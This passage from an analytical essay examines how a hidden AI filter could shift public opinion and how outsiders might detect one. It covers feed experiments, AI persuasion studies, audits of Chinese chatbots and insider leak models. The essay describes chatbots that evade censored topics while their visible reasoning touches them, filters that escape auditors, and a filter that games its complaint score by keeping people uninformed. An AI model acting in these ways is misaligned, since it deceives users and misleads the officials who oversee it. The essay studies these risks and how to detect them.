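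If citizens don't know about the filter, they take a clean record as proof of competence. The government can then protect all 70 incompetent ministers and win support for all 100, and citizens' average belief that a minister is competent rises from 0.3 to 1. So in this model, a known filter can change whom people support, but only a hidden one can change their average opinion of ministers.

### A filter nobody knows about

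Those citizens get one verdict on each minister, whereas real citizens read conflicting reports for years. Suppose 60% of reports are favorable under a competent government and 40% are favorable under a bad one. A reader who trusts what she reads multiplies the odds that the government is competent by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 after each favorable report, and divides them by 1.5 after each unfavorable one. In the long run, she will believe the government is competent if she sees more favorable reports than unfavorable ones, and bad if she sees fewer.

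Under a bad government, every 100 reports include 40 good ones and 60 bad ones. For the good ones to outnumber the bad, the filter has to remove more than 20 of the 60 bad reports, or over a third. If it removes 30, a reader sees 40 good reports and 30 bad ones. That is 57% good, close to what she would expect from a competent government, so the more she reads, the more confident she becomes in the false belief that her government is competent.

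If the filter removes only a quarter of the bad reports, she sees 40 good ones and 45 bad ones. She still reaches the truth, but she has to read about 3.4 times as many reports, because bad reports now lead by 5 in every 85 instead of 20 in every 100. The table shows how many reports a typical reader needs before she is 99% sure, if she starts by giving the government a 0.3 chance of being competent. The government is in fact bad in every row.

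| Bad reports removed | Does she know the rule? | Good reports among those she sees | Reports she needs | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 46 | Bad government |
| A quarter | No | 47% | 157 | Bad government |
| Half | No | 57% | 94 | Competent government |
| Half | Yes | 57% | 50 | Bad government |

A reader who knows that the filter removes half of the bad reports expects 75% of the remaining reports to be good if the government is competent, so 57% looks poor to her. She needs only about four more reports to reach that conclusion than she would with no filter. A reader who doesn't know about the filter draws the opposite conclusion from the same reports, so in this example nearly all of the government's gain comes from hiding the filter.

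Removing half the bad reports reduces the total number of reports by only 30%. An unsuspecting reader whose feed always holds more posts than she can read would probably not miss them, though she might notice if reports became scarce.

The one-third figure depends on how clear the evidence is. If a share g of reports is good under a competent government and 1 − g under a bad one, the filter must remove more than (2g − 1) / g of the bad reports. When g is 0.9, that is 89%. The mediocre filter in the earlier strike example hid 60% of the posts it was meant to find, which would be more than enough for mixed evidence but far too little for clear evidence.

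First-hand evidence also protects people from a filter's influence. With the original figures, someone who gets more than two-thirds of her evidence outside the filter will still see more bad than good, even if the filter removes every bad report it handles. A filter should therefore have the most influence on subjects people know about only from reports, such as a distant border war, and less on those they experience directly, such as the price of bread.

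### Whether people allow for what is missing

Selection neglect means treating the information one sees as if nothing had been left out. Readers who don't suspect an omission do this because they have no reason not to. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) tested whether people also do it when they have what they need to correct for the missing information.

Participants estimated an average from a set of numbers, some of which did not appear on their screens. They had enough information to account for the missing ones. A control group received the same information but saw every number. Some participants corrected fully for the numbers they could not see, but many others gave exactly the answer they would have reached by ignoring them. For example, if six numbers average 100 and the screen shows only the four highest, which average 120, a person who ignores the missing two answers 120.

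The later version of *What You See Is All There Is* adds that the missing numbers did not come to mind for many participants, and that the error became more common as the calculation became harder. Estimating what is missing from hundreds of posts a day is harder than a laboratory calculation, so we would expect people to overlook missing information at least as often outside the laboratory. But people in a country with a long history of censorship may be suspicious of official news in a way that participants are not suspicious of abstract numbers.

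These results make the difference between a known filter and a hidden one less sharp than in the models, because people can know that censors exist and still forget about them while they read. Suppose a filter removed half the bad reports, and 40% of readers allowed for the missing reports while 60% did not. The 60% would be sure that the government was competent and the 40% would be sure that it was not, although all had read the same posts. That would be a large change in opinion, but hardly a quiet one, since the two groups would argue.

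Leaving things out can also change what people believe about one another. Pan describes how users who can't find posts about a sudden event may conclude that nobody else cares about it. People who saw the event then become less willing to write about it, so even fewer posts appear. A filter would only have to start this process. Many people would then misjudge how many others shared their opinion of the government, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

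### Changing what people see for a few weeks

Researchers have tested something like a filter on social media, mostly in the United States. The simplest effect is on what people know. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes an experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. Researchers asked some of them to follow two news accounts for two weeks, while the rest followed accounts on other subjects. Those who followed the news knew more and held more accurate beliefs.

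Taking information away makes people less informed, at least slightly. In the experiment reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, people who deactivated their accounts became worse at telling real political headlines from invented ones. Their scores fell by 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a median person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Their knowledge of sport and entertainment did not change.

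Opinions have been harder to move. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a set of large experiments. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, which studied 23,377 Facebook users. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the platform spent three months demoting everything from friends, groups and pages on the user's own side of politics. Such content fell to 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

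Seeing fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users interacted more often with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have partly offset the reduction.

Another of the Meta experiments showed users posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a George Washington University institute. Their attitudes did not change either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that attitudes also stayed the same among users who were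 shown fewer reshared posts.

Two independent experiments on X did find changes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension acted on any post that expressed at least four. For one group of users, it moved an average of about 85 of these posts a day far down the feed, so they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. For another group, it added some.

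The experiment changed the feeds of 1,256 participants for a week in the summer of 2024. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could be as low as 0.15 degrees or as high as about 4. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but that difference was gone by the survey afterward.

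This is the closest anyone has come to testing quiet suppression, because a language model demoted posts by their meaning without notifying users. Asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Participants had installed the extension themselves and agreed to take part in a study, so they had more reason than ordinary users to look for changes.

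In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all such questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a median person to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

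Users who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, did not become less conservative. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had started following conservative activists the algorithmic feed showed them, and kept following them after the switch.

### Why the results differ

The Meta researchers demoted posts based on who shared them, regardless of topic. Only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed was political, and 55% of that came from like-minded sources. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by a third would therefore have removed political posts amounting to about 1.3% of the feed, or one post in 80. Piccardi and colleagues instead selected posts by their content and removed nine in ten of them, which is closer to how a national filter would work.

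The Meta experiments and the study by Gauthier and colleagues also measured different kinds of opinion. Many of the attitudes in the Meta experiments were long-standing, and people were also hearing about the election campaign through every other channel. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events, on which people may not yet have made up their minds. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions change faster and that political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change.

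The asymmetry on X suggests a further reason. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm affects politics mainly by changing whom people follow, turning it off for a few months would do little, even if it had influenced them a lot at the start. This explanation is uncertain because the people who switched the algorithm on in the X study came from the minority, about a quarter of the sample, who had previously chosen the time-ordered feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but they acknowledge that people who choose that feed may also differ in personality.

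The results also conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect on X's overall index was 0.12, so a slightly smaller effect on Facebook could have gone undetected.

None of these studies isolates the effect of omission very well. X's algorithm showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations, but it also showed them 27% more from political activists, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Piccardi and colleagues' first group comes closer because the extension only moved posts down, but it targeted hostile posts rather than facts about the government. Together, the studies suggest that changing a feed can shift some opinions slightly within weeks, without users understanding why. The shift on X came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly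 moved. A filter might likewise influence people who already lean toward the government and have little effect on its opponents.

### A filter that answers

A filter inside a chatbot can do more than remove posts. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a search engine sends people to pages to read for themselves, whereas a chatbot combines its sources into one answer. A user who sees ten search results can at least notice that they all come from state newspapers. Sadeddine and colleagues also worry that websites will lose their readers to chatbots and stop publishing. If that happened, a government would have fewer independent reports to remove.

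A chatbot can also argue persuasively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants moved 8.3 points toward the proposal after talking to a debater and about 13 points after talking to an AI.

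The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since been coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

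A persuasive answer can consist entirely of true statements. If there are 40 true things to say about a dam and 20 of them favour it, a chatbot that mentions only those 20 has said nothing false, and it has given the user far more information than a newspaper paragraph would. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the best systems could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. A national filter would control both how convincing a message is and how many people see it, and the researchers note that the number of people who see it can matter more in mass persuasion.

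Rewriting private messages would be a weaker method in one respect, because a friend's message is too short to hold 37 claims. Trust between friends might make up for this. Hackenburg and colleagues used strangers as persuaders, but they mention that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. However, the two friends could discover the rewriting by comparing phones.

The experiments show how much AI can persuade people who give it their full attention. Participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a passport office's opening hours will not stay to discuss immigration. The AI persuaders also faced no opposition, which is unrealistic in a free country but realistic in one where the filter has removed it.

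### From weeks to decades

The scenario involves years of control, and no experiment has lasted that long. We can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying short-term results. If the 2.1-degree warming that Piccardi and colleagues found in one week recurred every week, people would grow about 110 degrees warmer in a year, which is impossible on a 100-degree scale.

The effect over years depends on how quickly persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a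 detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

About 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after a median of ten months. Suppose a filter adds one point of influence every month. If influence fades at a constant rate, losing about 18% of what is left each month, the total levels off at just under six points. Most of that builds up in the first year, and another decade of filtering adds almost nothing. But the two measurements would fit equally well with a different pattern, in which 86% of the effect disappears quickly and the other 14% never does. Each month would then add 0.14 permanent points, which would total about 17 after ten years and keep growing.

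A filter might also make the effects of persuasion fade more slowly. Opinions may drift back after a persuasive conversation partly because people hear the other side again, and under a national filter they would hear it less.

Experiments on individuals miss another possible effect, which is that people whose views shift may influence those around them. When researchers change one person's feed, her friends, newspaper and television stay the same and pull her back toward her original views. A national filter would change everyone's feed at once. Suppose it moved each person by one point directly, and people also moved by half of the average change among those around them. The total would then be 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 points. The half is an invented figure, and news spread only modestly among the Beijing students, which suggests that the true figure may be low for facts that people don't find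 interesting.

The filter's effect on young people could matter more than either of these effects, because someone who grew up with it would not have earlier opinions to return to, as the adults in these experiments did. The nearest evidence comes from people who lived for decades under past regimes, but those regimes also ran the schools, so the effects of censorship and schooling are hard to separate.

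Over a long period, other forces work against the filter. When a war ends in defeat or a bank fails, people get first-hand evidence that has not passed through the filter. In the model of the reader and her reports, ordinary reports can take a long time to reverse a few years of accumulated false confidence, but a disaster that nobody could mistake for competent government changes her belief as much as a great many ordinary reports would.

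### A test that would settle it

Existing studies suggest that a filter can probably reduce what people know and move opinions on new or distant subjects by a few points. They don't establish whether it can change settled opinions or whether small changes add up over time. An experiment could answer both questions if it removed only one side of an issue, lasted two or three years, and measured opinions every few months instead of twice. It would also have to assign whole towns or circles of friends to the same feed, to capture how people influence one another.

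If opinions stopped moving after the first year and stayed within a few points of the control group's, that would cast doubt on the claim that filtering influences opinion, except in short campaigns. A gap that was still growing in the third year, and only on the filtered issue, would be strong evidence for the claim.

By the usual formula, such a study would need about 12,600 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, even if the researchers assigned people individually. Nyhan and colleagues had nearly twice as many people and could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Assigning whole towns would require even more people.

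It would also be unethical to hide true information from a town for three years to see what happens. Researchers could instead ask groups of volunteers to join, telling them that the feed would leave something out but not what. Enke's participants were in a similar position, and many of them ignored the missing information anyway. A cheaper test would compare people with different amounts of first-hand experience of a subject. If a country's filter removes complaints about hospitals, recent patients should think worse of the hospitals than their healthy neighbours do, and the difference should be larger than in a similar country without a filter.

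## Who could detect the filter's influence

Readers who know what a filter removes can correct for it, so a government that wants to change opinions has good reason to hide the filtering. It would have to hide it from the people whose messages the filter removes, the staff who run the system, and outsiders who can test it.

### Users and sudden blocks

People notice at once when a service they use every day stops working. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. In a sample of Instagram posts tagged with places in mainland China, the number of daily users fell from about 6,400 to about 3,400, so roughly 53% were still getting through the Great Firewall. Many must have been new to getting around the firewall, because VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

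A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to everything else the Firewall blocks. On the day Instagram was blocked, people in mainland China opened Twitter accounts at more than seven times the usual rate. Nearly 80% of the accounts these new users first followed belonged to entertainers and sports stars, but by their second day the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia also gained readers, including those on the Tiananmen Square crackdown and on the websites China blocks.

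Political scientists call this a gateway effect, and it depends more on habit than on anger. People wanted to get back on Instagram and came across politics in the process. But the effect on what they read was modest. Between 8 and 16 million people may have kept using Instagram, while the blocked Wikipedia pages gained about 160,000 views on the first day. Even if all those views came from these users, that is one extra view for every 50 to 100 people. Similarly, few of the students in the Beijing experiment looked for foreign news when they got free access to it.

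A crisis can lead people to bypass the Firewall even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that people who follow the news closely during a crisis can come across sensitive subjects unrelated to the crisis.

In Nepal, a ban on social media helped bring down the government. According to Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2026), police opened fire in September 2025 on young people demonstrating against corruption and the ban. At least 76 people died in two days, and the prime minister resigned on the second day. The protests also grew out of frustration with a stagnant economy, but the ban gave people all over the country the same grievance at the same time, which a filter that removes scattered messages does not do.

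### Messages that don't arrive

The WeChat user whose joke about immortality disappeared was unusually well placed to notice. He had the app open on two devices that showed different things, and a colleague could confirm that nothing had arrived. He also had reason to be suspicious, because Chinese platforms had just started suppressing discussion of Xi's remarks. Most people who get no reply to a message have none of these clues. Law's account rests on posts by two X users, which is too little evidence to show how often such messages vanish.

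A filter that removes many private messages gives many people a chance to catch it. Suppose it removes 100,000 a day, and one sender in 1,000 asks the recipient and works out what happened. That would be 100 discoveries a day, or more than 36,000 a year. But each of these people has seen only one failure, which could be a bad connection. To recognise a pattern, they would have to find one another, and they would probably search on the filtered network.

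People who post publicly have even less evidence of filtering, because no particular person was expecting the post. Readers are no better at detecting it, since most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X didn't notice that their feeds had changed. Users can therefore catch a filter that deletes private messages, but they are unlikely to notice one that demotes posts.

### Staff who might talk

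The staff don't have to infer the filter's existence, because they operate it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret, which he used to argue against theories such as a faked Moon landing. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance L that it has come out after t years is

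L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by then. These numbers give a p of 4.09 in a million per person per year. The same calculation for a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 insiders and six years, gives 245 in a million. The third case, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure as PRISM.

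The table applies the lowest and highest values to a filter that has run for ten years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure at 4 in a million | Chance of exposure at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 20,000 | 54% | over 99.9% |

A government that had automated most of the work could keep the secret quite easily at the lower rate, which Grimes chose in order to favour the conspirators. At the higher rate, even 200 people would be a serious risk.

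*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks after the paper, replaced the equations for groups that shrink over time. The original equations implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. The formula for a constant number of people remains valid and suits a filter that needs staff every day.

The corrected version also covers staff reductions. If a government cut its insiders from 20,000 to 200 after five years, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 33% at the lower rate. But this assumes that the 19,800 people who left can no longer talk. Censors replaced by a classifier still know about the filtering, and they may have less reason to keep quiet.

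The value of p is a bigger problem than the equations. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader of the original paper called the values "completely unsupportable". Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, and including them would lower p.

Hagen's objection to counting whole staffs as insiders, by contrast, raises the estimated chance of exposure. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew enough about PRISM to expose it, p would be about 100 times higher, and 200 true insiders would have a 54% chance of exposure in ten years. A government could not rely on the table's 0.8% figure, because it combines a leak rate per employee with a count of people who know the secret.

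Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Before Snowden, the technician Mark Klein said in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, had also raised the alarm. Little changed, and in Hagen's view Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Staff who work on a filter may find it easier to supply proof, because they can copy its instructions and training examples. The Baidu and Geedge leaks consisted of files, which researchers could check without trusting a witness.

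Grimes's model shows that the number of insiders matters, but its percentages are too uncertain to rely on. They also apply only when the influence is deliberate. If a filter has gradually started hiding posts about hospitals and nobody has noticed, even a large staff has no secret to leak.

### Outsiders who send test messages

Researchers outside the government can look for a filter without an insider's help. The simplest method is network measurement, in which a computer inside the country and another abroad try to reach the same websites and researchers compare the results. A false address, a broken connection or an unusually slow one suggests interference. The monitoring group GreatFire, for example, had records of exactly which Chinese Wikipedia pages the Firewall was blocking on the day in 2014 when Instagram was blocked. But this method can't detect what a platform does with a post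 after it reaches the platform's servers.

To detect the filter's influence, researchers need pairs of test messages that match in length, style and timing but differ in topic, such as a strike and a football match. They send the messages at random between accounts they control and count how many of each kind arrive. Some football messages will fail for technical reasons, so the researchers compare the failure rates of the two groups.

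The number of messages they need depends on the size of that difference. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a and b are the two failure rates, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The table shows the result when 2% of ordinary messages fail.

| Share of strike messages that fail | Messages needed in each group |
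|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% | about 130 |
| One third | about 20 |

Fifty accounts sending ten messages a day could complete the 4% test in five days and the 2.5% test in about eight weeks.

This makes it hard for a government to hide an influential filter. In the earlier example of a reader who learns about her government from mixed reports, the filter had to remove more than a third of the bad reports to mislead her. An auditor could detect that with about 20 messages in each group. Only weak filters are hard to detect, and one that stops one extra message in 200 is unlikely to change many minds.

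A government could try to avoid this by filtering only the people it most wants to influence. Suppose it removes half of all strike messages, but only for one recipient in twenty. The failure rate would rise from 2% to about 4.5%. A test with about 800 messages in each group would detect that increase if the test accounts resemble the people the government targets.

Real audits would be harder than this. If a platform treats all of one account's messages alike, researchers learn much less from 20 messages from that account than from 20 from different accounts. With 20 messages per account and a correlation of 0.1 between messages from the same account, an audit would need about 3,300 messages instead of 1,140. Auditors who test many subjects will also find some differences by chance. Testing each of the 38 categories in the leaked Chinese dataset at the 5% level would produce about two false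 alarms even if there were no filter. Correcting for this roughly doubles the number of messages needed.

A demoted post stays online, so researchers would have to detect demotion by comparing views between two groups of posts. Views vary a great deal from post to post. If they typically vary by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, detecting a 20% cut takes about 315 posts in each group, and detecting a 5% cut takes about 6,000. The posts would have to go to real readers, because test accounts that follow only one another would not reproduce the way a post spreads.

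The operator can also interfere with an audit. Fifty new accounts sending similar messages look like spammers, and the platform might block them for that reason alone. It might also recognise them as auditors and let everything through. Volunteers' own accounts would be more convincing, but people who help foreign researchers in a country with a national filter could face serious risk.

Above all, an auditor has to know what to test. Strikes and protests are obvious topics, but few people would think to test whether a filter hides notices about hospital opening hours. Accidental influence is therefore harder to find, though testing random samples of ordinary posts would help.

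### Asking a chatbot the same question

Chatbots are easier to audit because anyone can put the same question to several of them. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 displays before its answers. They chose 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives censored Chinese articles, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each.

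DeepSeek's service gave an error message or a blank reply for 12 of the topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. The model had started on the subject and then written about something else. By this measure, evasion was six times as common as open refusal. A user who saw only the answer would have had less reason to suspect censorship from an evasion than from a refusal.

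The researchers also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and found no refusals or evasions of this kind. This is weaker support than it sounds, because even if the true rate of evasion had been 11%, a set of 20 topics would have contained none about 9% of the time. The test also can't show whether the model avoids sensitive subjects or just handles Chinese ones badly. In a broader and more convincing comparison, Qiu and colleagues found that significantly fewer of the question's words carried over from the reasoning into the answer on the sensitive topics.

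They then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. In 52 cases on topics about particular events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. Some of these differences may simply reflect how the two models tend to write.

This kind of audit works only while the reasoning is visible and honest. A developer can hide the reasoning, or remove a subject from the training data so that it never comes up there. The audit contains a possible hint of this. About a quarter of the questions about Chinese history led to censorship, yet R1's answers on history stayed close to what V3 wrote from the same reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have moved away from the subject.

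An auditor can avoid this difficulty by comparing different companies' models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, so general differences in quality can't explain all of it. The choice between Chinese and English made less difference than the model's country of origin.

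Pan and Xu found a 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek, far above the 1.9% that Qiu and colleagues found, partly because Pan and Xu counted short apologies as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies. Pan and Xu also asked about dissidents and protests, whereas many of Qiu and colleagues' topics were broader social issues. A chatbot's "censorship rate" therefore means little unless readers know which questions were asked and what counted as a refusal.

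Users can at least tell from a refusal that something is wrong. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how three Chinese chatbots declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in detention. But one of the models that Pan and Xu tested described him as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Users who asked because they didn't know who Liu was would not recognise this as false.

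Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range, at about 8%. The evidence that Chinese models refuse more often is stronger than the evidence that they generally give false answers more often. Pan and Xu also caution that they compared existing models and did not show that regulation caused the differences.

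These comparisons treat American models as uncensored. The Oversight Board's test suggests that they are partly censored, since they too were more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism, which the board calls "censorship-by-proxy" (Fortune, 2026). An auditor who uses them as a standard may therefore underestimate how much a national filter removes.

A filter sometimes reveals itself by mistake. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. A tourist who gets that refusal learns, without asking about politics, that the chatbot has political limits.

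### From missing messages to changed minds

All these methods can show that a filter removes content, but not that the removal changed anyone's opinion. Suppose an audit proves that the filter removes half of all posts sympathetic to strikers, and surveys show that sympathy for strikers has fallen from 50% to 44% over three years. The filter may have caused the drop, but so may a long rail strike that made people late for work.

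To separate the two, researchers need a comparison group of similar people whose communication is not filtered. If a government introduced the filter in some provinces first, researchers could compare those provinces with the rest. If sympathy fell by six points where the filter was running and by four points elsewhere, the best estimate of the filter's effect would be a two-point drop. Detecting a gap of that size between two groups that started out alike would take about 9,700 people in each. Even then, a local scandal in one of the provinces could distort the comparison.

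The Instagram block shows how useful a comparison group outside the filter can be. The block explains the rush to join Twitter far better than the Hong Kong protests do, because Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong itself, where the Firewall does not apply, and rose little in mainland China during the first two days of the protests. But that comparison involved a sudden change in what people did, which left records within hours, while a slow change in what they believe leaves no such records.

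If a government switches on its filter everywhere at once, outsiders have no comparison group inside the country. They can look at neighbouring countries, though these have different news and governments, or at people who know the subject first-hand, such as hospital patients. The operator could do better by leaving a random 1% of users unfiltered and surveying them. It would then have the best evidence of the filter's influence and could keep that evidence secret.

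An auditor might prove within a week that a platform hides posts about strikes, but still not know after five years whether this changed anyone's opinions. A government could exploit this uncertainty by admitting that posts are hidden while denying that this affects anyone.

### Whether the findings would reach the public

People who discover a filter usually have to tell others through the network it controls. A language model can easily recognise a sentence such as "messages about the strike aren't arriving". Chinese censors evidently remove articles about their own work, since 49 of the 646 topics that Qiu and colleagues took from the archive of censored articles were about censorship, the media and control of information. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, its answer was that the government managed the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention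 of the Great Firewall.

The WeChat user published his discovery on X, which people in China can't open without a VPN, so foreigners could read about it more easily than most WeChat users. Someone with a VPN could pass the story on, though news from abroad spread little among the Beijing students. Some who heard it would already have known about the censorship and accepted it.

Word of mouth would work better for a finding that people can check. Two friends at the same table can send each other a forbidden phrase and see whether it arrives. They don't have to trust a foreign university, and a filter can't stop them from comparing phones. But the operator can allow that phrase as soon as the test becomes popular. Friends who then try it would see the message arrive and might conclude that the story was false.

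This defence is less useful against an audit that tests thousands of different sentences, because the operator would have to let through everything the auditors might send. Such an audit is also harder for ordinary people to repeat, so they would have to decide whether to believe it. A government can call a foreign audit propaganda, but would find it harder to say the same of a domestic newspaper's evidence, provided the newspaper was still free to publish when the evidence appeared.

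Whether the filter stays hidden therefore depends a good deal on when the government silences independent journalists. If they are still working when a strong filter starts, auditors could expose it soon afterward. If the government has already silenced them, auditors may learn just as much without the public hearing about it. That would be enough concealment for a government using the filter deliberately to change opinions.

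### How to test concealment

Researchers could measure how hard a filter is to detect by running one on a social network for volunteers who had consented beforehand. One team would randomly choose the filter's subject and strength, sometimes choosing no filter. A second team of auditors, using only ordinary accounts, would try to determine whether there was a filter and what it targeted. Researchers would also survey the volunteers regularly to see whether their opinions had started to shift compared with those of a group whose feeds were unfiltered.

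Auditors nearly always finding the filter before opinions changed would count heavily against the claim that a filter can be both influential and hidden from outsiders. The claim would look much stronger if opinions often changed first, or if the auditors reported a filter as often when there was none as when there was one. The researchers could also ask the volunteers what they had noticed, then let them discuss their observations on a network that the first team was allowed to filter.

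Better evidence about staff would have to come from history. When a government falls, its archives sometimes open, and they may include records of secret censorship programmes that nobody exposed at the time. Historians could list every such programme, estimate how many people knew about each, and check how many became public while they were running. If they found 100 programmes with 1,000 insiders each, running for ten years, and four had leaked, the rate would be about 4 leaks per million insiders per year. That would match Grimes's lowest estimate, but the calculation would also count the programmes that stayed secret.

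## Whether the filter could mislead the government too

In the accidental version of the scenario, the government doesn't know how the filter's target is changing public opinion. This can happen only if the filter can improve its score by changing people and officials mistake the better score for good news.

### How changing people improves a score

An induced preference shift occurs when a system changes what people want or believe because doing so improves the system's own score. Suppose a ministry gives its filter a better score when fewer complaints about hospitals stay visible. The filter can improve its score only by removing complaints or making people less likely to write them, because it can't hire nurses or otherwise improve the hospitals.

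Policy A removes complaints as they appear but misses some, so 1 unit (perhaps 10,000 posts) stays visible in every period. Policy B also demotes the news that prompts complaints, such as reports about waiting times. In the first period 2 units are visible, perhaps because regular readers complain that the news has disappeared. In the second period 0.8 units are visible, and the number then falls by a fifth each period as fewer people hear about the problems.

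| Period | A: visible | A: total so far | B: visible | B: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.51 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 | 5.46 |

A system that counts only one period picks A, but one that counts ten picks B, because B's total is about 5.5 units and A's is 10. The count is the same whether people are satisfied or uninformed, so the system can pick B without anyone telling it to keep people ignorant of waiting times.

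The result depends on how much people rely on the news. Someone who has just waited nine hours in a hospital will complain no matter what she has read. If such patients kept B's complaints at 0.9 units from the second period on, B's total would be 10.1 and A would win.

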